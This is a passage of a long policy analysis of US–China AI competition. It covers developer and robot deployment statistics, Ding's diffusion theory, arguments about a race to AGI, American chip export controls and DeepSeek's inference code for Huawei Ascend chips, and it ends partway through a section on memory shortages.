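| What the companies work on | US share | China share | US companies | Chinese companies |
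|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | 19% | 19% | 141 | 83 |
| Software only | 61% | 26% | 453 | 114 |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
| Transport | 15% | 26% | 111 | 114 |
| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 53 |
| Health and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
| Ground robots | 16% | 24% | 119 | 105 |
| Self-driving | 7% | 14% | 52 | 61 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 53 |

The usual contrast between American software and Chinese machines is clearer in the percentages than in the numbers of companies. The United States has almost as many AI developers working on transport as China does, and slightly more working on ground robots. But it also has so many software companies that its percentages for everything else are lower. Humanoid robots are the only category in which China has several times as many developers as the United States.

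However, the study almost certainly misses more Chinese companies than American ones. It relied mainly on English sources, and fewer Chinese engineers have public professional profiles. Its rule against doubtful wording would also have excluded companies about which little is known. Huxiu reports more than 140 Chinese humanoid makers, while the study's figures imply about 53 developers. Some of the makers not counted in the study may use another company's AI, but the gap is large.

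Missing information also makes some of the similarities less certain than they look. In each country, 19% of companies are known to use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. But the researchers could not establish the training method of 35% of the American companies and 60% of the Chinese ones. Among companies whose methods are known, the shares are about 29% in America and 48% in China. American companies mostly use reinforcement learning to improve the answers of language models, while Chinese companies mostly use it to control robots, cars and production lines.

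A person checked the classification of only 25 companies. Even if all 25 were right and the researchers picked them at random, as many as 11% of the whole set could be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. Errors of that size could easily explain the small differences in the table, but not the gap between 61% and 26% in software.

The study covers AI developers, so it does not measure how widely AI is used. A factory that buys an inspection system from another company, for example, does not appear in it. The study shows where developers expect to find customers or, in some cases, where their parent companies need help. In China, 16% of the developers make AI only for their own organisation, compared with 10% in the United States. Many of these Chinese developers work inside power grids, banks and telecoms operators that publish little about their AI, which is one reason outsiders know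 so little about AI in Chinese infrastructure.

### Robots at work and on stage

China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index. It also has the most industrial robots in place, as the Berlin research institute MERICS notes in *Embodied AI*. These figures are good evidence that Chinese factories are automating but weaker evidence that they use AI, because the counts include both robot arms that repeat a programmed weld and ones that can see and adjust to what is in front of them.

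Chinese companies made more than 97% of the roughly 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *China Humanoid Makers Hold 97% of Global Shipments, Report Says* (2026). Global shipments in the same period a year earlier were 5,100. The research firm behind these numbers expects about 60,000 for the whole of 2026, which would require manufacturers to ship more than twice as many robots in the second half as in the first.

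Counts of humanoid robots depend heavily on the definition. ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026) gives 2025 sales of 5,500 for Unitree and 5,168 for AgiBot, the two largest makers. AgiBot's figure includes robots on wheels and half-size models, according to *The Involuted Biped*. Counting only full-size humanoids reduces it to about 1,300. Unitree's figure leaves out two-armed robots on wheels. An analyst had earlier estimated Unitree's sales at 4,200, and the company publicly corrected the number upwards shortly before a hearing on its stock-market listing.

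China's lead is partly due to price. ITIF, a Washington think tank, says many Chinese robots are 80% as good as the best foreign ones and much cheaper, and that government subsidies encourage businesses to buy them.

A shipped robot may not be doing useful work. The Next Web's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* warns that many humanoids are better at demonstrations and dance routines than at reliable labour. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), some, such as UBTech's Walker S2, can do a limited range of real tasks, but neither China nor the West has built a fully autonomous one. The 97% share therefore reflects China's ability to make humanoids cheaply and in large numbers, and is a poor measure of how much work they do in factories.

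### Plans, pilots and routine use

Much of the confusion about China's AI deployment comes from failing to distinguish between official targets, demonstrations and routine use. This table sorts the main examples by how far they seem to have progressed.

| Use of AI | Evidence | Stage in China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 54% of world installations in 2024 | Routine, though many do not use AI |
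| Robotaxis and delivery vehicles | Services expanding across cities | Routine in some places |
| Phones with AI agents | Several companies have launched them | Early products |
| Humanoid robots | Over 18,500 shipped by Chinese makers in half a year | Mostly demonstrations and trials |
| Industrial AI agents | Official target of 1,000 by 2027 | Number in routine use unclear |

ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone with an AI assistant that operates apps for its owner, for example to order food. Brookings reports that such phones have had problems getting access to WeChat, which many Chinese people use to chat and pay. Without that access, the assistant is much less useful, even if its underlying model is good.

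Comparing Chinese and American use is even harder, and the most common figures are not really suited to it. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to several hundred models through one account. At the end of 2024, American models accounted for 85% to 90% of the text processed by its leading models, and Chinese models for almost none. By April 2026 the two countries' shares were level, according to Huxiu. Another RAND study, using global web traffic, found that the Chinese share had risen from 3% to 13%.

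These two results differ so much because they cover different users. OpenRouter's customers are developers who care about price and can easily switch models, whereas web traffic includes ordinary people who open a chatbot in their browser. Both sets of figures also count use by the model's nationality rather than the user's. When Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer its customers, that use adds to China's share even though Airbnb is American.

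A fair comparison would put the same detailed questions to similar companies in both countries. "Do you use AI?" is too broad, because a company where three accountants use a chatbot would answer yes, and so would one whose production line stops when a model detects a fault. More useful questions are how many employees use AI each week, which jobs it does without supervision, and whether the company would notice if the system stopped working. The evidence here is enough to say that China leads in making and installing robots, but not that a larger share of Chinese companies use AI.

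### Choice or constraint?

China emphasizes AI deployment partly by choice and partly because chips and money are scarce, but how much each reason matters is harder to judge.

Goujon and colleagues put more weight on constraints, and attribute China's focus on spreading cheap models largely to US export controls. Chinese AI also attracted far less private investment in 2025, $12.4 billion compared with $285.9 billion for American AI, according to CIW, although Chinese government funds make up some of the difference. Scarcity also led to techniques that happen to suit devices. For example, storing parameters as less precise numbers can let a model run outside a large data centre, possibly even on a personal device, according to Brookings.

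Scarce compute explains China's cheap models well, but it explains the country's robots less well. If the shortage had driven Chinese companies out of general-purpose AI and into factories, we might expect a smaller share of them than of American companies to build foundation models. RAND found the same share in both countries, though the share doesn't reflect how large or good the models are. MERICS finds that China's humanoid industry depends on Nvidia's AI chips and software, so a wish to escape American chips does not by itself explain why the government promotes the industry.

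There is also direct evidence that the Chinese government values physical AI for its own sake. It made embodied AI a national priority in March 2025 and introduced a system of standards for humanoid robots in 2026. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* finds that China is pursuing the field both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. On this view, a machine that learns by acting in the world might reach AGI by a different route from a large language model, so building robots would be partly an attempt to advance frontier AI rather than a substitute for it.

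The Chinese phrase usually translated as "general AI" may also mean something less ambitious than AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, defines it as AI with broad abilities that serves development goals such as higher productivity in manufacturing. Under that definition, the five-year plan's mention of general AI would fit the rest of the plan better than it first appears to.

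But policy cannot be the whole explanation. Chinese plans have also promoted neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's structure in hardware, and alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. RAND found that Chinese companies were no more likely than American ones to work on these technologies. Huxiu concludes that a government can provide money, orders and places to test products, but has trouble deciding for companies which technology they will use.

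Huxiu prefers an explanation based on the two economies, which seems the most convincing one for the physical side of Chinese AI. In the study, 56.6% of Chinese developers belong to a larger organisation with a different main business, such as making cars or running a power grid, compared with 28.8% of American developers. An AI team inside a carmaker will work on cars. Location matters too. Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, home to some of China's densest manufacturing, have 145 of the 438 Chinese companies, while California alone has 350 of the 743 American ones. Huxiu also suggests that American companies aim AI at expensive professional work, such as doctors' paperwork, because it offers the largest savings. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

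These explanations lead to different predictions for a China with plenty of chips. Chinese laboratories would probably train larger models and might charge more for them. Carmakers, grid operators and robot companies would have little reason to stop what they are doing, since they would still have their customers and factories. The State Council's AI Plus text supports both aims, calling for breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters alongside its plans for factories and farms.

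## Does wide deployment matter more than having the best model?

Wide deployment probably matters more if AI spreads as electricity and computers did, because those technologies made countries richer only after decades of adoption. The best model matters more if AI can soon do much of AI research itself, or if the most valuable work is too hard for the second-best model. The scholar best known for arguing that adoption decides technological rivalries between countries thinks the United States is better placed to win on adoption, though many people assume China would.

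### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, set out the theory in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. It concerns general-purpose technologies, which Ding defines in *China's AI Implementation Gap* as those that keep improving, come to be used in many industries and depend on other innovations for their benefits. Electricity, for example, raised productivity much more once factory owners had reorganised their factories around it.

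These other innovations take a long time to raise productivity. The United States saw the productivity gains from electrification only four decades after the first electric dynamo, Ding told the South China Morning Post in an interview excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026). Over such a period, a country's advantage depends on how many ordinary companies use the technology, and inventing it a few years early matters little because rivals have plenty of time to learn how it works.

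Those companies need engineers, so Ding's theory gives the most weight to education and training. Mechanics' institutes provided this through evening lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, and universities later did so through computer science degrees. Ding, who grew up in Iowa City, told the podcaster Kuo (2025) in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* that leadership depends on the channels between a country's Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities.

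According to the older "leading-sector" theory, power goes to the country that dominates innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. Ding uses Japan to test the two theories against each other.

### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and other advanced industries in the 1980s. On the leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because American companies adopted computers faster and in more parts of the economy. In Japan, computers changed service industries too little to raise national productivity much. Ding credits American education with training a broad base of people who could apply computers, as well as a small number of leading inventors.

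Even in the United States, the benefits of computers came late. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the boom in productivity did not arrive until the 1990s.

The political scientist David Kang offers a simpler explanation in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its GDP reached 71% of America's and its GDP per person about 85%. But he also says Japan had about half as many people, and half the population at 85% of the income would give an economy only 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects the strong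 yen of the time. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding allows, although population cannot explain why productivity took off in one country and not the other.

China has about four times America's population, so it does not face Japan's limit. As Kang points out, China could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the income per person.

Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody knows in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. This seems a minor problem for AI, which already has uses in most industries. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen pose the harder question of whether AI is unique because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent may be able to write the software that connects it to a company's records,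 which would reduce the need for scarce engineers. Adoption might then take years instead of decades, and the country with the best agents might also adopt AI fastest.

### Is China good at diffusion?

Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that scholars judge China's rise too much by its ability to produce new advances. He finds that the country has been much weaker at spreading them. His essay on AI gives several signs of this "diffusion deficit":

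- In 2018, more than 85% of American companies used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese share.
- In 2020, fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese companies had begun using data-based predictions in their business.
- China ranked 83rd in the world on a United Nations agency's index of access to digital technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States.
- China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States.

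Ding partly blames the government. Censorship and rules on storing data inside China make it hard for small companies to use foreign cloud services, and large state-owned companies worry about putting their data in anyone's cloud. Universities also lack the computing power and data to give students practical experience.

Most of these figures date from 2013 to 2020, and some are out of date. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but China now installs more of them than the rest of the world combined. Gradient Flow's *The Real AI Race* cites an IBM survey in which half of large Chinese companies were running AI in production, compared with about a third of American ones. It also reports that many Chinese hospitals adopted DeepSeek's models within weeks of their release in January 2025. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong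 AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in its ports, power grids and hospitals.

But Ding's argument is mainly about whether a small business in an inland province such as Qinghai, rather than a large company or hospital, can use what the best laboratories invent. None of this newer evidence covers such businesses. Large totals can also mislead in a country of 1.4 billion people. Graylin notes that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, which is about 7% of the population. In a six-country survey that Ding cites, 7% of American respondents already used ChatGPT daily in early 2024.

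The Chinese economy may also hold back adoption. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) points to weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. A factory that cannot sell what it makes has little reason to buy technology for making more. It may still want to cut costs, though, and according to Gradient Flow, fierce competition makes Chinese companies quick to adopt AI. Public opinion also helps adoption. In a Stanford survey cited by Dan Wang in his Hoover Institution essay, 84% of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

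The diffusion deficit therefore no longer seems to apply to factory automation or, perhaps, to large companies, but it may well persist among small ones. In October 2025 Ding still wrote that the United States was well placed to win the diffusion race, but he does not think its advantage is safe. In the January 2026 interview he said that the Trump administration had hurt the country's ability to spread AI more than it had helped. He had earlier warned against shutting out Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

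### How a lead of months could become decisive

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, Ding writes that many American national security officials see the contest as a sprint to AGI that will be over in a few years, while he sees it as a "diffusion marathon". On the sprint view, the first country to develop AGI gains a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage.

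Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this belief came to shape the Biden administration's chip policy, with encouragement from technology executives, investors and foundations. Graylin adds that its loudest supporters are AI companies and their investors, who want light regulation and government money. Those interests are a good reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't make it wrong.

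The argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. Researchers think of ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. A model that can do much of this work helps its developer build a better model sooner, and that model speeds up the work again. Goujon and colleagues report that frontier laboratories are beginning to use their models this way, and call it an early form of "recursive self-improvement".

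Suppose the leader is six months ahead and builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. In the six months its rival needs to build an equivalent, the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old speed, so the gap in capability doubles. But once the rival's research has also doubled in speed, the rival still reaches each new level six months after the leader.

Faster research therefore makes a lead more valuable without necessarily making it longer. The lead grows longer only if the rival can't follow the same path at the same speed. This could happen if the leader had many more chips to run AI researchers and their experiments. The leader could also keep its best models private so that nobody could distil them, or use its temporary superiority to hold the rival back. The first two seem quite plausible for the United States, because it has a large lead in compute and its laboratories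 already use some models before releasing them.

A lead of a few months at the frontier could also be worth a great deal if most of the economic value lies in complex tasks. Goujon and colleagues find that companies increasingly use frontier models for complex tasks with many steps and cheap open-weight models for routine ones. In hacking, the second-best model may be worth much less than the best, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

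### Why the lead might not last

Graylin doubts that AI has a finish line. He thinks AGI would be a changing set of technologies that competitors could copy, and he notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. Moonshot matched Claude Mythos 5 on several hacking tests within four months, which supports his point about copying.

The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Four years is several times as long as the current American lead in AI, and a great deal could happen in that time if AI were speeding up its own development. An atomic bomb could not help design the next one. Graylin argues more persuasively that a temporary advantage would fade unless the United States were willing to launch an all-out attack on China, which would bring devastating retaliation. But this assumes that China could still retaliate after such an attack, which believers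 in a decisive advantage doubt.

Graylin also says that AI models have become interchangeable, because the most-used model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. That is evidence that no company stays ahead for long, but it is much weaker evidence that the lead shifts between countries, since one American company may have replaced another.

Graylin's military evidence is more convincing. Approving a model for the most sensitive American military uses can take more than a year. He cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was 20 months old. If those reports are right, the American military was further behind the American frontier than Chinese laboratories were. Governments can shorten approval procedures, especially in wartime, but until they do, a better model in the laboratory adds little to military strength.

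### An illustration with numbers

The trade-off between quality and adoption is easier to see with invented numbers. Imagine two economies of the same size, each consisting of equally large companies. Country A has the better model, which raises the output of any company that adopts it by 10%. Country B's model raises output by 8%. If 30% of A's companies and 50% of B's adopt AI, the national gains are

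A: 30% × 10% = 3%

B: 50% × 8% = 4%

B comes out ahead with the weaker model. It would draw level with A at 37.5% adoption (3% ÷ 8%).

The result changes if only the better model can do some valuable task. Suppose this task adds another 5% to the output of each adopting company in A. A's national gain then rises to 4.5%, and B needs 56.25% adoption to match it.

Gains may also compound. If the gain per adopter grows by 20% a year in both countries as companies get better at using AI, B's lead widens. But if faster research makes A's gain per adopter grow by 20% a year while B's grows by 10%, A overtakes B in the fourth year, with no change in adoption.

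| Assumption | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Only A's model can do an extra task | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Both gains grow 20% a year, after four years | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| A's gains grow 20% a year and B's 10%, after four years | 6.2% | 5.9% |

Compounding can thus favour either country, depending on whether the extra gains come from using AI or from inventing it. B's advantage is also limited because adoption cannot go above 100%, while A's models can keep improving.

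The example assumes that each country uses only its own model, which understates A's options if A stands for the United States, because American companies can also use Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2 coding model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Graylin. By giving its models away, China therefore helps diffusion in the United States too. Chinese companies can't choose as freely, because their government blocks American models.

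### Deployment needs compute, and may improve models

Adoption and model quality are also linked, though the example treats them as separate. An AI agent uses chip time for every step it takes, so a country that wants millions of agents at work needs many chips to run them, even after it has trained the model.

China's disadvantage in compute is greater per person than in total. If the United States has seven times as much compute and China has four times as many people, the United States has about 28 times as much compute per person. The difference in what each population can use is smaller, because American data centres also serve customers abroad and Chinese companies rent chips outside China. But China still could not give its workers nearly as much access to agents.

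The chip shortage matters much less for factory inspection and other uses that need only a small model. Graylin says small versions of Alibaba's Qwen can run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. Scarce chips therefore limit long office and research tasks most, which is another reason for China to concentrate on factories and devices.

Chinese laboratories also have to divide their chips between customers and research. A popular product can slow work on the next model unless it earns enough to pay for more chips, and export controls may prevent a company from buying them even when it has the money. American laboratories earn far more revenue, according to Wang, so wide use of their models helps pay for the American lead.

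The USCC paper argues that cheap, open Chinese models speed up the use of AI in factories, logistics and robotics, and that this use in turn helps improve the models. Wang thinks the robotic route to AGI favoured by some Chinese researchers might work, but he is not sure.

How useful the feedback is depends on the data. Recordings of robots handling objects could help to train other robots, and American developers have fewer factories where they can collect them. Photographs of scratched metal parts will improve inspection systems but are unlikely to help a model write software or do mathematics. Factory owners may also refuse to share data that reveals how they make their products. China is therefore more likely to use the feedback to build better robots than to close the gap in general-purpose models.

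### When each bet pays off

The United States and China could both get much of what they want. The interviewee in a Harvard Kennedy School discussion of American AI policy sees no "single war" between the two countries. American companies might dominate automated research while Chinese companies sell most of the world's robots.

The American bet succeeds most clearly if AI makes AI research much faster and Chinese laboratories cannot keep pace with fewer chips. It could also succeed without that acceleration if the hardest tasks are worth far more than routine ones and Chinese models keep becoming capable of them later than American models. Either way, American companies and government agencies would have to use the models. A long lead would do little for an economy whose companies were slow to adopt AI, or for a military that took more than a year to approve each model.

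China's bet on wide deployment can succeed only if its models are good enough for most valuable work. That is likely if progress slows or if Chinese developers can keep copying new abilities within months. Adoption must also reach small companies, where Ding found China weakest, and there must be enough chips to run the agents they want.

Finally, Goujon and colleagues argue that China can profit from its strengths in networks and devices only if other countries let it sell to them. If the United States and its partners agreed on security standards that kept out Chinese connected equipment, China could be left with factories that make far more than it can sell. China could retaliate by withholding the minerals, magnets and batteries that American robot makers need.

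## Are chips and chip software separating into two systems?

The American and Chinese chip industries are separating, mostly because both governments restrict trade between them. Chip software is separating much less. DeepSeek now serves one of its models to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend chips, using a program that also supports Nvidia chips. But Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign machines and memory, so China does not yet have a complete chip industry.

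### American export controls since 2022

The current controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then produced the H800, a version of its H100 cut down to meet the new limits. DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

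A year later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to close loopholes, and the H800 was one of the chips that now needed a licence. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. A modern AI chip is of little use without it.

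The Biden administration issued a much broader rule in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put the weights of some closed models under export control. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Other countries therefore avoided the new licensing requirements, but the older controls on China stayed in force.

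The United States loosened its policy on chip exports to China in January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse a licence to sell advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance.

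To sell H200s to China, a seller has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The total computing power of the H200s it ships to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory also has to test each shipment before it leaves the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to enter the United States for testing, and President Trump has put a 25% tariff on those imports.

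On 31 May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that the controls depend on ownership as well as location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia needs a licence just as its parent does. This requirement dates from the 2023 rule, but Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes widespread confusion about whether it had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

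A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them abroad, as long as somebody else owned the data centre. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an opinion that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave in 2009 and repeated in 2014. The bureau reasoned that providing computing power over a network is not an export, because the chips stay where they are.

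The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended most of that freedom in November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company headquartered in China or with its ultimate parent there. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The same rules apply to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. Licence requirements were also added for chips going to five countries with a high risk of smuggling.

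"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The fastest chip eligible for sale to China under the January rule would score just under 21,000, so about 570 of them would reach the threshold. Frontier models need tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers any data centre that could train one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the bureau counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting work between sites.

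Two reports differ from the official text on the rule's timing. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says that the rule took effect immediately on 16 November. The bureau filed the text that day, but under its terms the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 19 November. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licences. In the official text, the 90 days, which end on 17 February 2027, apply to data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

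The rule allows some exceptions. The bureau will consider applications case by case, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. That exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can also train a language model.

The politics behind the rule also make its future hard to predict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, although the Commerce Department normally handles export controls. According to the Associated Press, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back related restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

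### Why China ordered so few H200s

Nvidia's H200 has been available to Chinese buyers, with a licence, since January 2026. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This seems odd at first, because Chinese laboratories constantly complain about a lack of compute and an H200 performs about 1.3 times as many operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 910C.

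The American conditions may have deterred some buyers. They include a tariff and a requirement that Chinese cloud companies disclose which Chinese customers will use the chips remotely. But the Chinese government has also limited H200 imports to protect domestic chipmakers, Brookings reported. Bessent gave no figures, so it is unclear from his remark how many orders companies chose not to place and how many their government stopped. He was also defending the administration's chip policy, and the January decision looks less risky if Chinese demand for American chips is low.

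The Chinese government has good reasons to prefer domestic chips, even slower ones. American policy on what China may buy has changed repeatedly since 2022, so a company that relies on the H200 could lose its supply at short notice. Every Ascend chip sold also gives Huawei money and experience for the next one. The government also funds chipmaking directly, and Goujon and colleagues put the latest national chip fund, Big Fund III, at $47.5 billion.

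### How a program reaches a chip

Developers usually program AI chips through several layers of software. These layers turn a line of Python, such as one that multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), into instructions for the chip. Nvidia supplies most of the layers for its chips through CUDA. Huawei's counterpart is CANN.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei | Work needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
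| Framework | Lets developers describe a model in ordinary code | PyTorch | PyTorch with a Huawei add-on | Usually little |
| Compiler | Combines operations and puts them in order | Compilers that use CUDA | Compilers that use CANN | Moderate, with much testing |
| Low-level routines (kernels) | Carry out each operation on the chip | CUDA libraries and custom code | CANN libraries and custom code | Heavy for custom code |
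| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | Nvidia chips | Ascend chips | New machines and networks |

Most of the difficulty is in the kernels. Multiplying two matrices that are *n* numbers wide takes *n*³ multiplications. If the chip fetched both numbers from its main memory each time, it would have to read 2*n*³ numbers. A good kernel instead loads square blocks of each matrix into a small, fast memory inside the chip and reuses them. With blocks *b* numbers wide, the chip reads only

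2*n*³ / *b*

numbers. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, at two bytes per number, that means moving about 2 gigabytes with blocks of 128, compared with 275 gigabytes without blocks. A bad kernel can therefore leave an expensive chip waiting for data most of the time.

The best block size depends on how much fast memory a chip has and how its cores share it, and Huawei's chips differ from Nvidia's in both. The Ascend 910B and 910C also have separate cores for matrix multiplication and for other arithmetic, so a kernel has to manage the movement of data between them. To make a CUDA kernel run well on these chips, engineers have to redesign it rather than just translate it, check that the answers still match (the two chips may round numbers differently) and then find out what is slowing it down.

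Huawei already supplies kernels for common operations, so a standard model may need little adaptation, but a model with an unusual design needs new kernels. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) writes that users of Huawei's Ascend chips long had to adapt the software for running large models themselves, at considerable cost.

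### DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips

DeepSeek has now open-sourced part of that work. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the program that runs its models for customers, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). In early December it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports.

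*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), explains how DeepSeek rewrote the code for calculations, memory access and communication between chips to suit Ascend hardware. The code also prepares the next batch of requests while the chips are working on the current one, so they spend less time idle.

DeepSeek's own figures for live use look impressive. Inputs averaged 98,400 tokens, about as much text as a short novel, and half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

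These speeds depend heavily on caching. Users often send the same long text again with a new question at the end, and an AI agent may go through the same files dozens of times. DeepSeek stores its earlier calculations and reuses them for 97.2% of the input, so only about 2,800 of the 98,400 tokens in an average request are new to the system. A completely new text of that length would take much longer.

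*DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) also reports DeepSeek's stated revenue of 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. This figure means little without the cost of the chips and electricity. DeepSeek places the system among the best in the world for speed and cost. A fair test of that claim would require running the same model on Nvidia chips with the same requests.

Other companies could not reproduce these results from the released code alone. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily that DeepSeek had not fully published the system that shares the cache between machines, or the one that spreads requests among them. The code still saves others a lot of trial and error.

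The release reduces Chinese developers' dependence on CUDA without committing them to CANN. A company whose software runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips can use whichever is available. It could move back to Nvidia if the two governments allowed it, though it would have to maintain two sets of kernels in the meantime.

### Training is harder to move

DeepSeek's December figures all concern running a finished model, which engineers call inference. Training one on Ascend chips would be a much harder test.

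A finished model's weights stay fixed, so engineers can spend months tuning the same operations for a particular chip. Requests are largely separate, so a fault may spoil only one answer. In training, thousands of chips work on a single calculation for weeks and exchange results after every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Small numerical errors can also build up until the whole run fails.

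Training a model also takes more memory than running it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, the planned changes to them and a record of earlier changes. Running the model needs one or two bytes per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, training takes about 1.6 terabytes and running takes 0.1 or 0.2, not counting the memory for the text being processed.

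Even so, running models on Ascend could help Chinese laboratories train better ones. Zhong expects it to free some of their more advanced chips for developing the next generation. If he is right, many laboratories will use both systems for years, training models on Nvidia chips and running them for customers on Ascend.

### How many chips can China make?

Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. The range is wide because two of the main inputs are uncertain: the yield, which is the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work, and how much of China's most advanced production goes to AI instead of Huawei's phones.

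The low estimate assumes that AI chips make up 25% of that production, while the high one assumes that they make up 50% and that half of them work. Doubling the share explains only a factor of two, so most of the remaining difference must come from yield. If nothing else differs between the two estimates, the low one implies that only about a fifth of the chips work.

Even 6 million chips would not put Huawei level with Nvidia, which shipped 6 million of its much faster Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, struggles to move beyond the "7-nanometre" generation because American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country. TSMC's capacity in more advanced generations is more than 11 times Huawei and SMIC's combined 7-nanometre capacity.

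#### The memory shortage

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could keep the real number of Ascend chips well below these estimates. This memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. The processor repeatedly reads the model's active weights from memory as it generates an answer, so a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time.

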